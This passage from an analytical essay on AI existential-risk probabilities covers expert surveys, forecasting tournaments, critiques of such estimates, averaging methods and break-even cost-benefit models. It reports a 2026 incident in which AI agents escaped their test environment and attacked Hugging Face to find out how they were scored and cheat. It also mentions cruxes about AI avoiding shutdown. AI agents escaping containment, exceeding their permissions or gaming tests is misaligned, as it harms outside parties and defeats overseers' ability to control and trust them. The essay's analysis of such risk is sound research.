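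People attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard differed even more from the researchers. Before the event began, their mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5 percent, roughly three times the researchers' mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference mostly to who chose to attend, along with changes in the question's wording and two more years of AI progress. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

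Irving's 50 percent comes from a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recorded 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had published 12 of the interviews. Palisade says the sample isn't representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, many interviewees came from safety teams, and people with something to say were more likely to take part.

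The AI Impacts sample is much broader but has the opposite gap. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it found names. Only 9 of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* said they worked at such a company. Staff at these companies may know more about the newest systems than outside researchers, but their jobs, shares and reputations also depend on AI being powerful.

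### Why the forecasters did not persuade each other

Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even among the most active and despite financial incentives. Several later blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads, often with people they knew only by username. One participant, who had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another suspected that putting people in teams had made them stubborn.

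The 2023 project was a better test, since the institute designed it around the disagreement. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

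That number is small because both sides expected similar things to happen soon. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had also agreed closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same predictions for the next few years, events in those years cannot show which of them is right about 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions, and produced 75 whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk.

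The cruxes showed what evidence would persuade each side. Theoretical arguments about misaligned goals had little effect on the skeptics, who said they would revise their estimates if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Years of progress without such demonstrations would have reassured the concerned group.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change the estimates?

Something close to such a demonstration took place in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to cheat on it.

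The attack gives skeptics evidence that AI agents can cooperate against an outside target without being told to, which many people had considered speculative. It falls short of the 2023 crux because the investigators described an attempt to beat a test, not an effort to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. People also stopped the attack, and stopped attempts are weak evidence of how often a more capable system would succeed.

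Even if both sides interpreted the attack the same way, it would not bring their estimates closer together. Suppose they agreed that such an attack was three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in any other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that each side assigns to catastrophe would then triple. The skeptics' estimate would rise from 0.12 percent to 0.36 percent and the concerned group's from 20 percent to 43 percent, more than doubling the gap between them. For the skeptics to reach 20 percent, the attack would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in any other.

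The published figures can't show whether anything like this happened. The newest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024 and those of the 272 experts from late 2025, both before the attack. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers after the attack, between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not plausible at all. The researchers rated plausibility and gave no probabilities, and there is no earlier round to compare their answers with.

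Nearly four in ten of the same researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 percent had preferred a slower pace. The difference is no evidence of a change, because the margin of error with a sample of 103 is about 9 points either way and the two surveys used different questions.

Some prominent people seem to have become more worried. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though he gave no number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing all humans, potentially within a decade. In December 2024 he had told BBC radio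 that the chance was 10 to 20 percent within three decades. Spread evenly over those periods, the earlier estimate is 0.35 to 0.75 percent a year and the later one about 1 percent, although "potentially" leaves the date vague.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at no less than 10 percent and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His interview and Hubinger's post both followed Coxon's resignation, and neither man gave an earlier figure for comparison. The attack, the resignation and the rapid improvement of AI models all happened within a few months, so even a clear rise in their estimates would be hard to attribute to any one cause.

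### No agreed center

Both sides of the climate dispute started from the same central range. Pindyck and Weitzman each chose a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed curve that agreed on moderate warming, so the curves differed greatly only at extreme temperatures.

For AI, even the median estimates differ widely. The two medians from 2022 differ eightfold, and those of the skeptics and the concerned group differ by a factor of more than 160. Climate scientists could also narrow their range by measuring temperatures and studying past climates, but nobody has observed a world with AI more capable than people.

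The size of the harm is also in dispute, as it was for climate. The climate experts Pindyck surveyed gave very different probabilities of large economic losses, but they were all estimating a loss of GDP, whereas the AI estimates cover harms from $100 billion in damage to the death of everyone. Climate economists also had emissions scenarios that tied a given amount of warming to a given year, while AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

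These differences change the result of a calculation like Jones's. With its units corrected, his model supports safety spending if the chance of extinction within about ten years is above roughly 2.4 percent. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is well above that threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below it. The tournament experts' 3 percent covers the whole period before 2100, so it exceeds the threshold only if at least four fifths of that risk falls in the next ten years. The published medians do not show how the experts spread the risk over time.

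## Are those estimates good enough for policy?

The estimates fall on both sides of the thresholds in models like Jones's, so a government using such a model would have to decide which estimate to trust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that it should trust none of them. They object to governments using AI risk forecasts to justify restricting what people may do, but not to the forecasts as research or as an aid to private companies.

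A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by counting how often similar events (a reference class) have happened, as car insurers do with past accidents, or by deriving it from a theory that people have good reason to trust. Without either, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a probability is a guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable reference class for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is no tested theory either. Astronomers can estimate the rate of huge asteroid impacts from small ones because physics governs both, whereas AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it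 must match the brain, but those estimates don't cover the chance of losing control of it. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

Putting numbers on such guesses can mislead the people who use them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a techno-optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower.

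Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes a reason to the people who would have benefited, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but treat reasons for underestimating it as outside their scope.

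They do not seem to have changed their minds. The copy of the essay on their website in mid-2026 has no revision note, and their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) continues the argument. According to the review *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue there that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their critics at the AI Futures Project dispute six of the longer essay's claims, including that people can keep AI safe by controlling it even if its goals are wrong.

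### Can anyone measure skill at forecasting rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether a good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster who cannot fully explain an estimate. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that ordinary scoring methods barely penalize errors about rare events.

They illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but never reports less than 1 percent. F is the better forecaster, but G misstates the probability of only about one event in a hundred.

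The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. After N forecasts, luck still moves each forecaster's average by about √(0.1/N). For luck to become small next to F's advantage, N has to be of the order of

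1/ε⁴ = 100 million (logarithmic score) or 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion (Brier score)

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

The conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different events, in which case most of the luck comes from the 99 percent of events on which they would have agreed. If they forecast the same events, that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those are for events with a true chance below 1 percent, so a test of only rare events could be much shorter. Larger errors are even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing none if 1 percent were right.

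So skill at forecasting rare events is measurable in principle, but nobody has yet published a record that could settle whether estimates of AI catastrophe are good enough for policy. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions. A record built on rare floods or bank failures would also face the objection that AI is different.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range, though they add in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the mean. If a forecaster thinks 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent are equally likely to be the right probability, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 3.4 percent. An expected-utility calculation needs the mean, even though it looks inflated.

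In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 tournament questions to resolve. Superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate, and short-run accuracy had practically no correlation with views on long-run risk. The results therefore don't help anyone choose between the experts' estimate of 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

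That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point but weakens two others. They had said that if anyone's forecasts deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because subject experts tend to forecast worse. On these questions the experts did not forecast worse, and on AI they did better. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6 percent. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that combining forecasts improves them, but the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Neither result shows that anyone can forecast extinction, and extending current trends was more accurate than most individual forecasters.

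### Does ignorance favour doing nothing?

Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably raise the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, so by their own argument they cannot be confident of it. Englander accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

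Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had earlier accused the economist Tyler Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he showed how easily the choice of reference class can support either side. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0 percent. But by his count, a more intelligent species has wiped out an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, every time one succeeded another, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

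Alexander's own default does no better. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But AI will either kill everyone, permanently disempower people without killing them, or do neither, and these three outcomes cannot each have a probability of 50 percent. The estimate then depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, so total uncertainty supports neither a low estimate nor a high one.

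The label also fits Cowen better than it fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to act, though not by restricting development. They can defend that position by appealing to the burden of proof rather than a low probability. The philosopher Huw Price replies to this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, and Price argues that people must work with rough, contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

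This reply is a strong argument that a government cannot avoid judging the risk. It is weaker on who must prove what, because a legal system can assign the burden of proof to one side and often does. But the principle that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on also protects people who don't want to bear the risk. A company that builds a dangerous system because it believes the danger is negligible exposes everyone else on the basis of a belief that many reasonable people reject. Whether inaction needs as much justification as restriction depends on whether one sees that exposure as something the government permits or as something that merely happens.

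Another reader of the essay argued in a comment at AI Snake Oil that any way of setting priorities reflects a decision about likelihood, even if the decision-maker claims to be uncertain. For example, a government that accepts Jones's growth model and rejects a two-year delay acts as if the chance of extinction were below the break-even probability.

Policymakers might instead reject the delay because they doubt it would remove much of the risk, which would raise the break-even probability. Their rejection therefore reflects their beliefs about both the probability of catastrophe and the policy's effect, and an outsider cannot separate the two. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they doubt the effect.

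They also feared that cost-benefit analysis would use a 1 percent risk to justify draconian measures such as stopping AI development. Whether it does depends on the model. In Jones's second model, launching the AI at a 1 percent risk is the better choice under every assumption in his table, while Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse in their main case. The two models value life differently, so an official who accepted the 1 percent estimate would still have to choose between them.

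### What a reasoned guess is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events, and that their objection is empirical. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability expresses the result of weighing arguments more clearly than words do. For example, "unlikely" covers both a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance of landing people on Mars, but a space agency would plan differently for each. He adds that good forecasters' probabilities have proved accurate on questions such as elections, although that evidence comes from fields where forecasters get regular feedback.

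An estimate is easier to criticize when its reasoning is shown. A reader of AI Snake Oil multiplied five probabilities: 95 percent that people build AI with human-level abilities, 65 percent that they build powerful agents before it is easy to give them the right goals, 20 percent that the agents' goals go wrong anyway, 50 percent that such agents could take over, and 15 percent that well-behaved AI fails to stop them. The product is about 0.9 percent. Raising only the last figure to 60 percent gives 3.7 percent, so anyone who disagrees can see which step matters. Another reader objected that a single chain of steps leaves out most of the many routes to disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) instead classifies the ways humanity might survive and derives rough estimates of doom from them.

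This answers the complaint that the estimates are only feelings, but it does not make them accurate, because each of the five inputs is still a judgement about something nobody has observed. People can, however, argue about each step separately, and tests or incidents may eventually provide evidence on some of them.

Alexander also argues that a probability need not convey how much evidence lies behind it. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The two are equivalent for a single bet, but in a series of bets it helps to toss the second coin a few times before betting much on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on this kind of difference, and say AI forecasts lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. If two governments both estimate a risk at 3 percent, one from good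 data and the other from guesswork, they may therefore have good reason to act differently. The second has more to gain from research and from choices it can reverse.

### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

The reliability of an estimate matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

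P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's.

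Ord and colleagues support the one-in-a-thousand figure with a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny given to leading ones. They also give examples of expert error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A safety study for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the reasoning had overlooked a form of selection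 bias, which arises because people can only observe a planet that has survived.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, because no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

For AI, this is a good reason to distrust extremely low estimates, like the one in a million at the bottom of the tournament's range. Suppose a skeptic has an argument for that figure, but accepts a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong and thinks the risk would then be 5 percent. The overall estimate becomes 0.05 percent, 500 times as high but still far below the 2.4 percent at which spending becomes worthwhile in Jones's corrected model. To reach that level, the skeptic would have to accept, for example, a 25 percent chance of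 being wrong and a 10 percent risk in that case.

Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error in the argument behind a forecast hardly changes an estimate of 10 percent and lowers one close to 100 percent. Arguments about AI are much less secure than those in physics, so the correction could be large even for moderate estimates, but it could raise or lower them. For example, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, but accepts a 20 percent chance that their argument is wrong and would put the risk at 1 percent if it were, should lower their estimate to about 8 percent. Many forecasters may already have allowed for their own errors, in which case correcting their numbers again would count the same doubt twice.

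The original criticism also applies to the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so the correction has to be a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that these two inputs are very hard to estimate, and suggest finding independent arguments for safety, each of which still holds if the others fail. A skeptic about AI risk could offer several: that very capable AI is far off, that its goals will be good, and that people could contain it anyway. But these may fail together, because if AI turned out to be far more capable than expected, it would probably arrive sooner and be harder to contain.

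In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg cites a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers a nuclear chain reaction would not blow up New York, because the reaction had died out in a recent French experiment. Engineers then changed the conditions by using plutonium and materials that slow neutrons down. Sandberg sees the same weakness in arguments that AI is too unreliable to improve itself, since evidence from today's systems may not apply to systems deliberately built to work better.

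He also shows where this reasoning can go wrong. Some people believe in demons, and a doubter who moved even 1 percent of the way towards their view would have to treat an army of demons as a 1 percent risk. Ord and colleagues address risks with no plausible mechanism, such as a dropped pencil destroying the world. They argue that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel. AI risk has a proposed mechanism, and AI agents have already attacked an outside company against their operators' wishes. These are reasons to give AI more attention than demons, but they don't establish how probable a catastrophe is.

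### Total risk and the risk a policy removes

Even a perfectly accurate probability of doom would not be enough to choose a policy. Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter at AI Snake Oil, observed that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, while a forecast of doom usually gives only the total risk. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and were sure that people would deflect it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but people would still need to deflect it.

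The same mistake can be hard to spot in an AI forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the risk of extinction is 10 percent without a certain safety law and 4 percent with it, and that the law is 90 percent likely to pass. The forecaster's total risk estimate is then 4.6 percent. A legislator who knows that the law would cut the risk by 60 percent, and applies that to the published total, will expect a reduction of 2.8 percentage points, but the forecaster's own estimates imply a reduction of 6 points. The published total falls as forecasters become more confident that governments will act, which makes the case for acting appear weaker.

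Two forecasters can also both put the risk of catastrophe at 3 percent and disagree about policy. One may expect heavy precautions to bring a 30 percent risk down to 3 percent, while the other thinks the risk is 3 percent whatever anyone does.

Sharpe thought the problem was worse for AI than for climate change, where analysts can compare a policy with a world in which nobody cuts emissions. AI companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so a world with no safety work is not a realistic baseline. He concluded that the probabilistic approach is entirely useless for AI. That goes too far, because an analyst can assess a measure by comparing forecasts with and without it, even if both assume other safety work.

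Some AI forecasters already state what they assume about precautions. Williams's 70 percent, for instance, applies if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. Policymakers would also need a matching figure for a world in which governments do.

Asking forecasters for the probability of extinction both with and without a strict law creates another difficulty. Governments may be most likely to pass such a law after a frightening incident, so a forecaster might reasonably think extinction more likely in worlds with the law than in worlds without it, even if the law helps. The question has to be about the effect of passing the law in otherwise identical circumstances. The answer would also be a guess, with the same problems of evidence and track record as the total probability, although researchers can test parts of it, such as how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving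 AI.

### A plausible probability

Pindyck agreed with much of this criticism when the subject was climate. In a 2013 paper, he called the standard models "close to useless" for analysing policy and said they created an illusion of knowledge and precision. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he wrote that economists know neither the right probability distributions nor the right equations to apply them to. In an article for the Cato Institute, he described estimates of the economic loss from 5°C or more of warming as "pure guesswork".

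Yet a review of his book *Climate Future* for the Independent Institute quotes him as saying that people should push hard to cut emissions with whatever sensible instruments are available. The reviewer replied that it is hard to decide what is sensible when one knows so little. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of such estimates but reject costly restrictions, so the estimates' unreliability is not enough by itself to justify either acting or waiting.

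Pindyck's rule for a near-existential threat needs only a probability that is "not totally improbable", so a lower bound will do. Ord and colleagues' argument helps to supply one, since it is hard to be sure that the chance of an AI catastrophe is below, say, one in 10,000. That may be enough to justify a cheap measure such as Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI safety. For a long delay or a ban, the break-even probability runs from under 1 percent to well over 10 percent. A plausible estimate is not enough to settle those cases, because most of the estimates in that range are plausible to somebody.

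Applying his rule also requires knowing what a policy would achieve. For climate, the experts he surveyed at least largely agreed on how fast emissions would have to fall. Nobody has identified an equivalent quantity for AI that a regulator could measure and reduce to lower the risk by a known amount.

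## How can policy be chosen when the estimates conflict?

A government can't wait for forecasters to agree about AI, so it needs a way to turn conflicting estimates into one decision. It can average them, calculate how high the probability of catastrophe must be to justify a policy, look for policies that help at any probability, or give extra weight to the worst case. The same estimates can lead to different policies depending on the method.

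To compare the methods, suppose five forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years at 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 3 and 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but published estimates differ by at least as much.

### Averaging the estimates

If extinction would be an equally large loss whichever forecaster is right, the benefit of removing a given share of the risk is proportional to the probability of extinction. A government that gives each forecaster a one-in-five chance of being right should then spend as much on reducing the risk as if it were certain that the probability was the mean, 3.1 percent.

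Other averages are much lower. The median is 0.4 percent, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 0.43 percent. The table shows how each average responds when one forecaster changes an answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.43% |
| Highest rises from 12% to 24% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 0.49% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.17% |

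The forecaster at 12 percent contributes more than three quarters of the mean, and the top two contribute 97 percent of it. Extreme opinions dominate this mean much as extreme temperatures dominate in Weitzman's fat tail. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the mean cannot become infinite. Even if the highest forecaster were certain of extinction, the mean would rise only to 20.7 percent.

The choice of average can decide the policy. With its units corrected, Jones's spending model justifies safety spending when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The mean forecast is above that threshold, but the median and the geometric mean are below it. The mean would also fall below it if the government gave the highest forecaster less than about a 14 percent chance of being right and divided the rest equally among the others.

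The mean is the right average when one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it in the case of two experts who give 10 percent and 1 percent, which have a mean of 5.5 percent. The popular alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. This gives 3.2 percent for the two experts and 0.44 percent for the five forecasters. However, one overconfident person can lower the result too much, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero.

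Sometimes, though, an extremely low estimate reflects real knowledge. If four outsiders put the chance of a bank failure at 10 percent and the bank's auditor puts it at 0.01 percent, the mean is still 8 percent, so the auditor's estimate barely affects the result. The geometric mean of the odds gives the auditor's estimate more weight, and it often predicts ordinary events, such as geopolitical ones, better than the mean.

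The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether the government combines the forecasts before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that an incident should triple the odds of extinction. With the geometric mean, the government gets 1.3 percent either way. With the mean, it gets 8.8 percent if it combines the forecasts first, but 7.8 percent if the forecasters update first. The difference disappears if the government also gives more weight to the forecasters who had considered the incident more likely, as Bayes' rule requires.

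Neither average works if the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 1 percent, and each then finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 10 percent. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence should estimate about 55 percent, but any average of the two estimates is 10 percent. This problem probably matters little for AI, because most forecasters have seen the same public evidence.

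The median protects against a few careless or exaggerated answers, so it is useful for summarizing a survey. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle, so it can't be used to calculate an expected loss. For a cost-benefit decision about AI, the mean seems the best choice, because forecasters start from very different assumptions and have rarely persuaded each other, so their estimates look more like the results of rival models than repeated measurements from one instrument. The mean's main drawback is that it depends on who gets included.

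The mean can still mislead when the benefit isn't proportional to the probability. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent a year, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and a government trusts them equally. If it averages the estimates first, it gets 5.05 percent a year, which implies a 0.6 percent chance of surviving a century. But the chance is almost zero if the first expert is right and about 90 percent if the second is, so the government should put it at about 45 percent. It should work out the consequences of each estimate and then average those.

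The same applies when effectiveness varies with the risk. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A policy would remove 60 percent of the smaller risk but only 10 percent of the larger one, because the problem is harder in that case. The policy removes 0.6 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.55. Multiplying the average risk (3 percent) by the average effectiveness (35 percent) gives 1.05 points, almost twice the actual average.

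### How high would the probability have to be?

A government can work out what probability would justify a policy and then judge whether the real one is higher, without having to choose an average. Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, worked backwards from what governments already spend to the probability that the spending implies. In his calculation for a bioterrorist attack that would kill 100 million Americans, described in the magazine Reason, he valued the loss at $1 quadrillion, so annual spending of $2 billion implies a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. If people think an attack is more likely than that, the government is spending too little.

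The result depends on which spending is included. Reason's writer added up spending on a wider range of defences against bioterrorism and guessed that it implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which he thought would be hard to dismiss as too low. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

That assumption matters a great deal for AI. The world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, by the estimate quoted earlier, and American lives are worth about $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. Posner's method divides the first figure by the second, which implies a probability of 1 in 34 million a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which suggests that spending is about 1,700 times too low. But if the money removes only one part in 1,700 of the risk, the spending is worth just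 what it costs. Posner's method therefore can't separate the probability of catastrophe from the effectiveness of the spending.

In his book on catastrophes, Posner argued that cost-benefit analysis is useful even if the probabilities are only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation. Parson (2007) reviewed the book in *The Big One* and agreed that catastrophic risks deserved more attention, but thought Posner had developed the framework thinly and applied it unevenly. Posner had also set aside the danger from superintelligent machines, on the grounds that it was decades of scientific progress away.

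One of Parson's examples shows when wide bounds are enough to choose a policy. Safety studies of a particle accelerator put the yearly chance that it would destroy the Earth below limits that ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Suppose the loss is valued at $1 quadrillion. If the accelerator's research is worth $100 billion a year, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, and the accelerator should run under any of the limits. If the research is worth $1 billion a year, the break-even probability is 1 in a million, and the limits don't settle whether it should run.

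For AI, we can find the break-even probability from the condition under which Jones recommends no spending. Solving it for the risk gives

δ₀ = 1 / (a × φ × v)

where φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, a measures how quickly spending removes it, and v is the value of survival in years of consumption. At his baseline, φ is 0.5, a is 6.9 and v is about 120, so the break-even risk is 0.24 percent. His approximation, which sets a at 5, gives 0.33 percent. Both figures contain the mismatch of units described earlier. With the units corrected, they are ten times as high, at 2.4 and 3.3 percent.

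His danger falls within ten years, while the 2022 tournament asked about extinction by 2100. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, warns against comparing figures for different periods. He imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average, and points out that annual costs must be compared with annual expected losses, not total ones. By that standard, warning systems would be worth their cost, but moving people away from most coasts would not. The table converts the tournament's estimates to a ten-year period, first assuming the same risk every year and then assuming that all of it falls in the next ten years.

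| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Ten-year risk if spread evenly | Ten-year risk if it all comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| AI experts' median | 0.39% | 3% |
| AI experts' upper quartile | 1.6% | 12% |

With the published threshold of 0.24 percent, the superforecasters' median estimate justifies spending only if most of the risk comes early, while the experts' median justifies it either way. With the corrected threshold of 2.4 percent, even the experts' upper-quartile estimate is too low to justify spending if the risk is spread evenly over time. The two groups' estimates therefore lead to different decisions only under some assumptions about timing, and more precise estimates of the total risk by 2100 would help little without estimates of when it would occur.

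The break-even risk also depends on Jones's guess that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. If it would eliminate only 20 percent, the corrected break-even risk is 7.5 percent. At 80 percent it is 1 percent, and at 99 percent, the top of the range he considered, it is 0.36 percent. If the spending would eliminate almost none of the removable risk, no probability of catastrophe is high enough to justify it. A government could therefore accept the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and still support the spending, or accept the experts' estimate and oppose it.

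Break-even analysis is more useful when it is used to calculate how much a policy must reduce the risk. A program that costs each American $560 a year, 1 percent of consumption, costs $5,600 over ten years. If a life is valued at $10 million, the program breaks even, without discounting, by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.056 percentage points. That is about 1/180 of the total risk for someone who puts it at 10 percent, and about one-seventh for someone who puts it at 0.38 percent.

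### One budget for many possible cases

In Jones's simulations, each planner knows the size of the risk and how well spending works before choosing a budget. A real planner has to choose one budget without knowing which set of inputs is right, so the simulations' average budget of 8.1 percent of GDP is not a recommendation.

Climate economists use the same shortcut, which Crost and Traeger (2013) describe in *Optimal climate policy* as an averaged sensitivity analysis. It shows how the answer varies with the inputs, but it assumes that all uncertainty disappears before the first decision. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) formally set out the shortcomings of this approach, then use a recursive method in which a planner makes decisions over time while still uncertain.

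A planner who can't tell which case is real should raise spending until the cost of the last dollar equals its average benefit across all the cases. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice in Jones's published model satisfies

(1 − s)^(−2) = E[a φ δ₀ v e^(−as)]

The left side is the marginal utility of consumption with risk aversion of 2. E is the average over his ranges for the inputs. The table compares the result with his averages. The last column measures income and the value of life in the same units.

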